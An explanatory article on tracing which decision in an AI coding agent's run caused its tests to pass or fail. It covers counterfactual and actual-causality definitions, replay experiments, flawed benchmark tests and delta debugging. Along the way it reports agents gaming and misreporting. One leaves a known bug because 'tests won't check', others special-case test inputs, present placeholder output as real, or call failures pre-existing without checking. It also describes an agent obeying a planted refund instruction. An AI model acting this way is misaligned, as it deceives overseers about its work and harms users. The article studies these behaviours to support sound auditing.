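# Finding which decision made an AI coding agent's code pass or fail

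## What a coding agent's run contains, and why its transcript does not show the cause

An AI coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and tests its edits until it submits a change. One attempt involves dozens of decisions, and a final set of tests produces a single result, pass or fail. An *attribution* is a claim that a particular decision, or set of decisions, caused that result. Finding the cause is like debugging the process that wrote the code, rather than the code itself. A programmer can usually reproduce a bug by rerunning the program, but an agent that repeats a task will often write different code.

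### The parts of a run

Researchers mostly study coding agents on tasks from the history of real repositories (a repository is a project's code together with its past versions). *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) builds each task from two consecutive versions of a project, one from before its developers resolved an issue and one from after. The agent starts from the older version, called the base commit. The changes to test files between the two versions later serve to judge the agent, and all the other changes form the reference patch. The agent also receives a task statement, which contains a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests will call, since a correct solution that used other names would otherwise fail.

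A *run*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the task statement to the submitted change. The model only produces text, so a program called the *scaffold*, or harness, gives it tools, executes its actions and returns the results. Each *step* consists of the model's reasoning, the action it takes and the observation the scaffold returns. The reasoning text is the *chain of thought*, and the written record of all the steps is the *transcript*. Runs are long. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 70 steps per run on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

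Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the exchange down formally. At step *k* the model receives a context $C_k$, generates a response $G_k$, and the environment returns a result $R_k$. If the scaffold only ever adds to the conversation, the next context is

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k,$$

where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. Whatever the model wrote at step 3 is therefore still part of its input at step 60, and so is whatever the tools returned. An early mistake can shape many later steps, none of which contains a fresh mistake of its own.

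Part of the cause of a failure can also lie in the scaffold, outside any step the model took. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorted failed runs by the earliest stage that went wrong. For a Mistral model, the share that first went wrong at finding the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4% when the scaffold offered only a command line.

At the end of a run, the agent submits a *patch*, the full set of its code changes. A patch consists of one or more *hunks*, each a contiguous block of changes. Evaluators then run two kinds of tests that the agent has not seen. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) defines a fail-to-pass test as one that fails at the base commit and passes with the reference patch applied, so it checks whether the agent did what the task asked. A pass-to-pass test passes in both states and checks that the agent broke nothing. The attempt succeeds only if it passes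 every test of both kinds. This pass or fail result, called the *verdict*, gives one bit of information about a run of some 70 steps.

### The Redis case

One of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, on the task flipt-492cc0b, is small enough to follow in full. Flipt is a server for feature flags, which developers use to turn parts of an application on and off. It can keep recently used data in Redis, a fast database, to answer more quickly. Operators write the Redis settings in a configuration file, which Flipt's loader reads and checks. The task required Flipt to reject certain invalid Redis settings.

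The agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, added a method named `validate` to the Redis configuration. It wrote in its chain of thought that "the config loading will call validate on RedisCacheConfig because it has a validate method". This was wrong because the loader validates only the top-level sections of the configuration, and Flipt's *Overview* of its settings lists the Redis options under `cache.redis`, one level below the top-level section `cache`. So the new method never ran, and Flipt still accepted the invalid settings.

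As five steps, the run looks like this:

1. The agent reads the issue.
2. It opens the source code of the loader.
3. It states that the loader will call `validate` on the Redis configuration, and opens the file that defines that configuration.
4. It writes the `validate` method, together with a test that calls the method directly.
5. It runs that test, sees it pass and submits the patch.

The five-step layout is a simplification. The false claim, the method and the defect come from the study, but the agent's own test and the verdict do not. Suppose a fail-to-pass test gives the loader a file with an invalid Redis setting and checks for an error. The loader returns no error, so the test fails and the verdict is a fail.

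### Three misleading places to look

The first error message comes from that last test, and it concerns the loader. But the loader works as Flipt's developers wrote it, and the agent never changed it. The run itself contains no error message, since step 5 ends with a passing test. In other runs the transcript does contain an error, and it helped the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a run on a task for the web browser qutebrowser in which the model Qwen3.8 assumed that a library treats the version numbers 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal. A check that the agent had written failed, and the agent dropped the assumption. A search for the first error in that transcript would find the step that prevented a defect.

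The last action is no safer a guess. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier, and the confirmation is even further from the cause. In the Redis case, the submission at step 5 likewise let the defect through but did not create it. It was the last chance to catch the mistake, and agents often miss that chance. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming jobs, found that failing agents often stop early and report success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

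A reviewer who looks for bad practice would probably choose step 4, because a test that calls a method directly cannot show whether anything else calls it. Step 4 is partly to blame, since a test that went through the loader would have exposed the problem. But if the claim in step 3 had been true, the patch would have worked with the same method and the same weak test. Steps that look bad are also common in runs that end well. Wang and colleagues found that 96.7% of the passing runs contained at least one faulty claim, meaning a checkable statement about the task or the code that the evidence contradicts. In one passing run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misdescribed how qutebrowser names its site-specific workarounds. The description was wrong for an existing workaround but right for the one the agent was adding, so the error did no harm.

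Readers of transcripts often miss the cause. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports a small experiment in which ten technical readers found the root cause from the raw record 42% of the time. Shah reports that the best language-model judges identify the exact step about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

### Counterfactuals, interventions and confounders

"If the agent had understood the loader at step 3, the patch would have passed" is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Every attribution contains one, at least implicitly. The transcript records only the run that took place, so even a close reading cannot confirm a counterfactual.

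An *intervention* tests one by changing a single step on purpose and rerunning everything after it. In the Redis case, the investigator would restore the run as it stood after step 2, replace the false statement about the loader with a true one, and let the agent carry on. The new part of the run is the *continuation*. The old steps 4 and 5 can't be reused, because an agent that understood the loader correctly might put its check somewhere else and write a different test. An intervention that supplies a better step, or tells the agent what was wrong, is a *correction*. The investigator can also give no hint and draw the step again from the same model in the same state, which is *resampling*.

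Shah points out that the model's choices are partly random, so one intervention can lead to many different continuations. The outcome of an intervention is therefore a distribution, such as seven passes in ten continuations, and the investigator needs repeated runs to compare these pass rates.

Comparing many finished runs can show which behaviours go with failure, but not whether they cause it. There may be a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the agent's behaviour and the verdict and so makes them look causally linked. Task difficulty is an obvious example. If agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail more of them, long runs will fail more often than short ones, even if stopping them earlier would not make any of them pass. The model's ability can also be a confounder, if weaker models write fewer tests and fail more often.

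Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, give a toy example of a score that predicts failure very well but contains nothing about what happened in any run. A model solves easy tasks with probability 0.9 and hard tasks with probability 0.1, and the two kinds are equally common. The score depends only on whether the task is hard. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranks the failed run as the likelier failure 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Given two runs of the same task, it does no better than chance. An intervention avoids this problem because it keeps the task, the model and all the earlier steps the same.

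### Why auditors ask

An auditor is anyone who examines a run afterwards, whether a developer, a benchmark maintainer or a team that trains models. Auditors most often want to know what caused the result so that they can choose a fix. If the cause was the false claim in step 3, the fix is to make the agent check how code behaves before relying on it. If it was mainly the weak test, telling the agent to test through the real entry point may be enough. If it was a scaffold that hid half of the loader's file, neither of these fixes would help, and a third would be needed.

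Another reason is to decide whether to try again. Shi and Assunção distinguish a hard issue, which most models fail, from a weak model, which fails many issues, and from a bad run, in which a model fails an issue it solves on other attempts. They recommend stopping or involving a human when the issue is hard, switching to a stronger model when the model is weak, and retrying only after a bad run. In their toy example, a retry succeeds 10% of the time on hard tasks, which account for 90% of the failures, and 90% of the time on the remaining failures. Bad runs are not rare in practice. In a pilot with two older Llama models, which attempted each of 522 issues at least four times, differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and the difficulty of the issue accounted for 53%.

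The cause of a pass matters too, because tests cover only part of what a task requires. The qutebrowser run with the harmless misdescription also contained a harmful decision. The agent left in an assignment that makes a new method wrongly show up when a web page loops over an array, and its stated reason was that "tests won't check". The tests didn't check for this, and the run passed. To judge whether a pass is deserved, an auditor has to find out which decisions led to it.

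Training a model on the verdict alone rewards or penalizes every step of a run equally, so a penalty for the Redis run would discourage the sensible decision to open the loader as much as the false claim about it. Labels for single steps would be more precise, but wrong labels would reinforce the wrong steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that verified claims could serve as step-level rewards.

### One transcript is one draw

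A language model writes by drawing one token, a small piece of text, at a time from a probability distribution. The same agent could therefore have produced many other runs on the same task, and the transcript records only one of them. To measure how much runs differ, Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try. In five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A stronger agent, built on Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on a single try, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% all five times. It was steadier, but its results still varied between runs on many tasks. On a set of 45 tasks, *When Agents Fail* (2026) reported that the rate of success in at least one of four runs was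 19.4 percentage points higher than the average success rate.

Runs still vary when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, is set to zero, because of rounding in parallel computation and the way servers batch requests. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten passes through the benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues also compared runs token by token and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of their length, after which the small differences grow into different strategies.

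In the Redis case, three different situations could have produced an identical five-step transcript. The false claim may have been a slip that the model would avoid in nine redraws out of ten, in which case a retry is the simplest remedy. The model may instead make the same claim nearly every time it reads this loader, so that a retry would mostly repeat the failure. Or the patch may have had a second defect and would have failed even if the model had understood the loader perfectly.

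To tell them apart, an investigator has to run the agent again from a chosen point, usually many times, and even that may not be enough. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) recorded one run per issue and resumed it repeatedly from selected points. At a cost its authors considered feasible, the replays showed how uncertain the task's outcome was, but not which steps that uncertainty came from.

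## Choosing what "the step that caused it" means

Two investigators can agree on every fact about a run, including the results of its replays, and still name different steps as the cause, because "cause" has several precise meanings. These meanings lead to different experiments. Under most of them, the false claim at step 3 is the cause in the Redis case, as long as the misplaced check was the patch's only defect. When a run contains several mistakes, which step counts as the cause depends on the meaning used.

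### The but-for test and actual causality

The simplest meaning comes from the law: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a formal version, in which variables describe the situation and equations say how each depends on the others. Suppose that the variable *X* had the value *x* and that the outcome φ occurred. Then *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of φ if there is some other value *x′* for which

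$$[X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi,$$

meaning that if we set *X* to *x′* and let everything that depends on it follow, φ does not occur.

Steps 3 and 4 of the Redis run both meet the but-for test, since either a true claim about the loader or a software test that went through it would have kept the patch from failing. Step 5 also meets it if the agent could have run one more software test instead of submitting. The but-for test therefore identifies three of the five steps as causes. An auditor who wants a single answer needs another rule, or a way to divide the blame among the steps, such as the Shapley value.

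The test can also show that a step was not the cause. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that must write a stable sort, one that keeps equal items in their original order. The design document specifies quicksort, which is not stable, and a second document gives the implementation details. Replacing the design fixes the program, but replacing only the implementation details does not reliably fix it, so the design counts as the cause.

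Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general definition, *actual causality*, in 2001, because the but-for test misses some obvious causes. In the modified version of 2015, *X* = *x*, where *X* may now be several variables at once, is an actual cause of φ under three conditions:

- **AC1.** Both *X* = *x* and φ actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set *W* of variables, with actual values *w*, and another setting *x′* of *X*, such that $[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
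- **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that the investigator may freeze some variables at their actual values. Steps 3, 4 and 5 each pass the but-for test with nothing frozen, so all three are actual causes of the Redis failure. AC3 rules out causes that include unnecessary parts, such as "the false claim together with the reading of the issue".

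Earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator give *W* values that it never had. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the earlier ones. The reverse does not hold, which matters for passing runs. Suppose an agent adds code to handle a lost database connection, and the connection never drops during the tests. The earlier versions can count that code as a cause of the pass, because the run would have needed it if the connection had dropped. The modified version does not count it as a cause by itself.

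### Definitions made for agents

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wrote the definition that most later work on agents starts from. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, mostly on general research questions. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. For a single agent, the definition reads

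$$\Delta_t(\tau)=1 \iff Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0, \qquad t^*=\min\{t:\Delta_t(\tau)=1\}.$$

Any step with Δ = 1 is a decisive error, and the earliest is the *decisive step*, *t*\*. In the Redis case that is step 3. The steps before *t* stay unchanged, and the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for the *critical failure step*, which is the first of the failures behind the bad result "from which the agent does not recover". A failure is any point at which the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome. This definition again gives step 3, because the agent never revisited its claim. But the paper also calls the critical failure the first *unrecoverable* one, which is a different condition. The Redis agent could have recovered at any time before it submitted, so on a strict reading the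 answer would be step 5. The first wording is easier to apply, because the transcript shows whether the agent did recover but not whether it could have.

Since an agent can pass on one continuation and fail on the next, a cause can also be a matter of degree. On the probabilistic reading, the effect of step *k* is the change in the chance of success:

$$P(\text{pass}\mid a_k \text{ replaced by } a')-P(\text{pass}\mid a_k \text{ kept}).$$

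*ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, scores a proposed repair this way. Five times, it restores the environment, inserts the replacement action and lets the agent finish. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtracts the second success rate from the first. The placebo is necessary because an agent may recover from its own mistake on another try. If the Redis agent passed four of five continuations with a true claim and one of five with the false one, the effect of step 3 would be 60 percentage points. This measure also applies to passing runs, unlike the decisive and critical steps, which are defined only for failed runs.

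### Two cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose the Redis run had one more step, just before the submission, in which the agent gave a setting the wrong default value. The misplaced check causes one hidden test to fail, and the wrong default causes another to fail. The agent would have made the second mistake whatever it believed about the loader. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the verdict unchanged, so no step counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though each mistake is enough to fail the run.

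Halpern discusses the same structure using a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. Freezing variables at their actual values doesn't single out either mistake, because the other one still makes the code fail. Only changing both prevents the failure, so the two mistakes together are the actual cause and each is *part of a cause*. This answer is useful to an auditor because both mistakes need fixing.

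The critical failure step is still step 3 because it comes first, so the wrong default goes unidentified. The decisive step depends on how one interprets Zhang and colleagues' definition. If the investigator corrects step 3 and makes all later actions correct, this removes both the false claim and the wrong default, so the run passes and step 3 is decisive. If the investigator corrects only step 3 and the agent continues from there, it sets the wrong default again and no step is decisive.

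Such failures are common. Wang and colleagues traced 127 failed patches to faulty claims, and in 47 of these runs, two to four claims lay behind the defects. They corrected these claims one at a time, 102 in all. The agent repaired the linked defect 91 times but passed the task only 9 times. Correcting all of a run's claims together resolved 10 of the 47 runs, so other defects must often have remained. Lyu and colleagues found a similar dependence in teams of coding agents. In 78.8% of cases, the choice of programming language affected correctness only when other features were changed along with it. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by asking about one failing test instead of the whole verdict. For the test that loads an invalid Redis file, step 3 is a but-for cause again.

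In the second case, a date-parsing function works at the base commit, and the agent's edit at step 10 breaks it. At step 30 the agent replaces the whole function with a new version that is broken in the same way, and a pass-to-pass test fails. If the agent had skipped just one of these edits, the other would still have made the test fail. The but-for test therefore again identifies neither step as a cause, even though only the code from step 30 is in the patch.

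Halpern's example of this structure has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. He solves it by adding variables for whose rock actually hits. For the two edits, the corresponding variables record whose code survives. Let *E* and *L* stand for the early and the late edit, and *S* for survival:

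$$S_L = L,\qquad S_E = E\wedge\neg L,\qquad \text{fail}=S_E\vee S_L.$$

In the actual run the early code did not survive, so $S_E=0$. If we freeze $S_E$ at that value and remove step 30, the original, working function remains and the run passes. Step 30 is therefore an actual cause. Removing step 10 does not produce a pass, whichever variables we freeze. But if the investigator leaves out the survival variables, the two edits look like two independent defects, and the pair is the cause under the definition. The answer therefore depends on how much of the mechanism the investigator models. Halpern accepts this, and says that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

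The analysis also assumes that the agent would have rewritten the function even without step 10. If the agent rewrote it because step 10 broke one of the agent's own tests, then without step 10 it would have made neither edit, and step 10 is a but-for cause after all.

### Total and direct effects

A step can therefore matter in two ways, through what it leaves in the patch and through how later steps react to it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a draft by a single author, separates them:

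$$TE(k)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid do(a_k:=a'_k)\,]-y,$$

$$DE(k)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid do(a_k:=a'_k),\ \text{later actions as in the original run}\,]-y.$$

Here *y* is the observed result, *Y* is the result after the intervention, 𝔼 is an average, and *do* marks a value the investigator sets on purpose. The *total effect* (TE) is measured with later steps free to change in response to the intervention, while the *direct effect* (DE) is measured with those steps held as they originally were.

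If an investigator corrects the claim at step 3 but pins steps 4 and 5, the agent writes the same method and the same test, and the same patch fails again. Step 3 therefore has no direct effect, although its total effect may be the whole difference between failing and passing. No step that only reads or reasons has a direct effect, because the hidden tests run on the patch alone. An investigator can therefore use direct effects to find the edit that put a defect into the code, and total effects to find the decision behind that edit. Pinning steps can also make a run impossible. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, for example, the editing tool replaces an exact piece of text, so a pinned edit would fail if an earlier step no longer produced that text.

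Mahale works through a chain of four steps, two of which do nothing. The others are a retrieval, whose result is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a later tool call, which copies that result 90% of the time. The final score is the average of these two results. In the observed run, both were 1, so the score was 1. Redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 lowers the score to 0.75 on average, a direct effect of −0.25. If the tool call can respond to the new retrieval, the score falls to 0.5 on average, a total effect of −0.5.

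That total effect assumes later steps reuse the original run's random draws, a technique called common random numbers. With fresh draws, the idle first step also scores −0.5, because redrawing it also redraws the retrieval. A placebo like the one in *ReplayRCA* removes this false effect. In Mahale's chain, subtracting the placebo's average instead of the observed score gives 0 for the idle step and −0.45 for the retrieval.

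A step can affect the outcome even when its total effect is zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call in this chain does the opposite of the retrieval. The two paths then cancel exactly, so the retrieval's total effect is zero even though its direct effect is 0.25 in size.

Even investigators who use total effects can choose different steps. Shah uses a *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest step that still measurably affects the result when redrawn. In 60 simulated runs of the chain, this rule selected the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest total effect under common random numbers in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while choosing the largest total effect finds the step whose own action made the difference.

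### The alternative to the step

The result of every formula above depends on the replacement, *x′* or *a′*, that the investigator chooses. Suppose the Redis agent passes 80% of the time when it understands the loader and never when it doesn't. If the model makes the false claim in one redraw out of ten, resampling step 3 yields a pass rate of 72%. If it makes the claim in nine out of ten, the rate is 8%. Replacing the step with an expert's correction gives 80% in both cases. So in the second case, step 3 is a major cause compared with what an expert would have written, but a minor one compared with what the model usually writes. The first comparison is useful for improving the agent, and the second for deciding whether to retry. If the model makes the claim every time, resampling never changes the step, so it can't measure the step's effect. Mahale therefore recommends reading any zero effect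 alongside the share of redraws that changed the action.

An expert's alternative can also help too much, since writing the full solution into step 1 would rescue almost any run without showing that step 1 was at fault. Wang and colleagues limit the help to a message that corrects one claim. They send it just before the submission, because replaying from the claim itself might produce a patch too different from the old one to compare. Their replays therefore show whether the agent can repair a finished patch once it knows the truth, which is not quite the same as showing what it would have written if it had known from the start.

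The third option is to remove something. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deletes one document from a list of ten results and replays the run from there. The remaining list of nine is still ordinary input. Removing a whole step is riskier, and Mahale rejects it because it puts the agent in a situation its normal behaviour would not produce. Without step 3, the Redis agent would have to add a method to a file it had never opened, and its next actions might be a reaction to that gap.

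For these reasons, *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) specifies both an intervention and a control condition at each point in a run. For example, after a failed coding submission, it compares adversarial feedback with neutral feedback. An attribution must also specify what the step is being compared with. "Step 3 caused the failure" is incomplete without "compared with a true statement about the loader".

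### Blaming the earliest error

Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error as the main cause. This gives one answer per run, which a benchmark needs. It also suits how agents work, since later mistakes may follow from an early one. In the Redis run, the misplaced method and the weak test are both consistent with the false claim, so reporting three separate causes would be odd.

Agents make many errors and repair many of them. Wang and colleagues found an average of 21 faulty claims per run, and in failed runs only about one in 26 of these led directly to a defect, so the first false claim in a transcript is unlikely to be the one that caused the failure. In a task on the chat client Element, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the wrong function for checking a server's policy, then read the existing tests in the next step and switched to the right function. Scaffolds can help agents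 make such repairs. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* returns tool errors to the model and checks Python files for simple mistakes after each edit. Multiple failures in a run are also common outside coding. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, and 68% of the runs contained at least two.

The decisive step avoids this problem in principle, because correcting a harmless error should not change the verdict. Taken literally, though, the definition can still select a harmless error. If the investigator makes every later action correct, correcting the first mistake always produces a success, whether or not that mistake did damage, so the decisive step is always the first mistake. Barke and colleagues found a label in Who&When that shows a similar problem. The coordinating agent had recovered from the marked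 failure by handing the work to a different agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when it invented a file or path. The people who labelled Who&When had to pick the most serious of several mistakes by reading the logs, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

An investigator can fix the definition by letting the agent continue on its own several times after the correction and comparing the pass rate with that of a placebo correction. Without such replays, the critical failure step is the better convention because it skips errors that the agent fixed. It still leaves out the second of two independent defects, so an auditor who finds several unrepaired errors should list them all.

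### Which definition serves which purpose

The Redis answers below assume a single defect, except where the table mentions the wrong default.

| Auditor's purpose | Definition to use | Answer in the Redis case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to retry | Change in the chance of a pass when the same model redraws the step | Step 3, if the false claim was a rare slip |
| Decide what to teach the agent | Decisive step, with the agent continuing by itself after the correction | Step 3 |
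| Label many failed transcripts without replays | Critical failure step | Step 3 |
| Find the edit that put the defect into the patch | Direct effect | Step 4 |
| Explain one failing test | But-for test | Steps 3, 4 and 5, each by itself |
| List what must change when a patch has several defects | Actual causality, modified version | The false claim and the wrong default together |
| Find the last chance to prevent the failure | Point of commitment | Step 5, if a redraw sometimes adds a test through the loader; otherwise step 4, if redrawing it still helps |

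## Checking the verdict and tracing it to the changed lines

The patch is a good place to start an attribution. An investigator can remove a hunk, rerun the tests and compare the results. Unlike replaying the run, this requires no model calls, and the same code under the same tests normally gives the same result. These experiments show which changed lines produced the verdict, and the history of those lines leads back to the agent's steps. None of this helps if the verdict is wrong, so the investigator should check the verdict first.

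### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified every problem they reported. In 59.4% of the audited tasks, the tests or the task description had serious flaws. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for functions that the description did not specify in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

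One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In a task on the mathematics library SymPy, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

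Flaws like these can make even a careful attribution misleading. In the pylint task, the agent's choice of name passes the but-for test, because a different name would have turned the fail into a pass. But the fault is in the task's test, since nothing in the task description would have led the agent to the right name. Attributing the failure to this choice therefore gives a developer nothing to fix in the agent.

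The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks on which o3 struggled. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The article also said that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals look good.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined each task several times with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of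 the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

The Redis case comes from SWE-bench Pro, so anyone auditing a failed run on this benchmark should compare the failing test with the task statement before looking for a mistake by the agent. If neither the statement nor the surrounding code determines the behavior the test checks for, the verdict is weak evidence about the agent's decisions.

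### Flaky tests and faulty environments

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or on the order in which the tests run. Even rare random failures matter, because a patch has to pass every test. If a task has 50 tests and each fails at random 1% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect patch fails with probability

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39.$$

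A wrong environment can also cause a failure, which then recurs on every rerun. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), who built *CodeTracer* to locate errors in agents' runs, discarded 825 of 6,109 runs because misconfigured environments or corrupted task files made the output unreliable.

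The investigator can detect both problems by running the failing test several times on each of the agent's patch, the base commit and the reference patch. Mixed results on the same code mean the test is flaky. If the test fails consistently with the reference patch, the environment or the test is faulty. If a pass-to-pass test already fails at the base commit, the agent did not break it.

Agents often claim that they didn't cause a failure, but they rarely check. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a feature to build in several stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run ended in a failure. The agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of these, but it had first run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23. Such a claim in a transcript is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

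### Passes that a patch does not deserve

Tests can also be too lenient. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers named insufficient test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

In the simplest kind of undeserved pass, the patch leaves out something that no test checks. Wang and colleagues describe a qutebrowser run in which Qwen3.8 decided that the command parser only had to accept a new argument, and left the accompanying command suggestions switched off. An end-to-end test covers the missing behaviour, but the benchmark does not run it. A patch can also pass its tests and still make the software worse. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) found patches for the compiler project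 LLVM that passed its regression tests but reduced performance. Other patches achieved the optimization but failed because the tests compare the compiler's output with exact text patterns.

*Special-casing* is a more deliberate form. The code recognizes a test's input and returns the expected answer without computing it. For example, if a test checks that a function adds up the list 1, 2, 3, the patch might return 6 whenever it receives that list. The evaluation's tests are hidden, so an agent can special-case only inputs that it guesses or finds in the task statement or existing tests. Running the function on other inputs reveals the special-casing. Li and colleagues saw related behaviour on tasks that none of their five models could solve, where agents presented placeholder output as real results. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent at Meta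 whose developers trained a language model to judge its patches and catch those that pass a test "in an inappropriate manner". The model was correct for 86.7% of the patches it rated low-quality.

An agent's code can also pass because of information from the model's training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, in the web framework Django, need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. The code was correct, but it passed because of that remembered detail, which replaying the run would not remove.

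The usual way to expose an undeserved pass is to run more tests on the finished patch. In *FEATUREARC*, 273 runs passed the tests for their last stage, but 69 of them (25.3%) failed a second set of tests that checked the complete feature on the same code. New tests can also be flawed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked the tests for some of their tasks by running them on correct alternative solutions, which an overly strict test would reject, and on deliberately faulty ones, which an overly lenient test would accept.

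### Finding the hunks that broke a test

If the verdict is sound and a pass-to-pass test fails, something in the patch broke it, because that test passed at the base commit. Reverting one hunk at a time may be enough to find the cause. But hunks can depend on each other, and *n* hunks have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

*Delta debugging* is a systematic way to search them. Andreas Zeller introduced it in 1999 in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, where it found the one change behind a failure among 178,000 changed lines of the debugger GDB. In 2002 he and Ralf Hildebrandt published a more general version in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, which also shrinks inputs that crash a program. Applied to hunks, it works like this:

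1. Divide the suspect hunks into *n* groups, starting with *n* = 2.
2. Apply each group alone to the base commit and run the test. If the test fails with one of them, keep only that group as suspects, set *n* back to 2 and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, apply all the suspects except one group, for each group in turn. If the test still fails, discard the omitted group, lower *n* by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
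4. If the test passed every time, double *n*, up to the number of suspects, and return to step 1. Stop if every group was already a single hunk.

Suppose a patch has eight hunks, and a test calls a function with empty input. The original code checks for empty input twice, once in the function and once in the code that calls it. Hunk 3 removes the first check and hunk 6 removes the second. Either check alone prevents a crash, so the test fails only when both hunks are present. The table shows the search, without the combinations whose result is already known.

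| Suspects | Hunks applied | Test result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both pass | Divide into four pairs |
| 1–8 | 1, 2; 3, 4; 5, 6; 7, 8 | All pass | Omit one pair at a time |
| 1–8 | 3–8 | Fails | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3–8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Passes | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 3–8 | 3–6 | Fails | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 3–6 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All pass | Omit one hunk at a time |
| 3–6 | 4, 5, 6 | Passes | Keep 3 |
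| 3–6 | 3, 5, 6 | Fails | Discard 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3, 6 | Fails | Discard 5 and stop |

The search takes 16 test runs, whereas trying every combination of hunks would take 256. It ends with a set of hunks that makes the test fail, and removing any one of them makes the test pass again. Hunks 3 and 6 therefore each meet the but-for test, at least when the investigator applies only those two.

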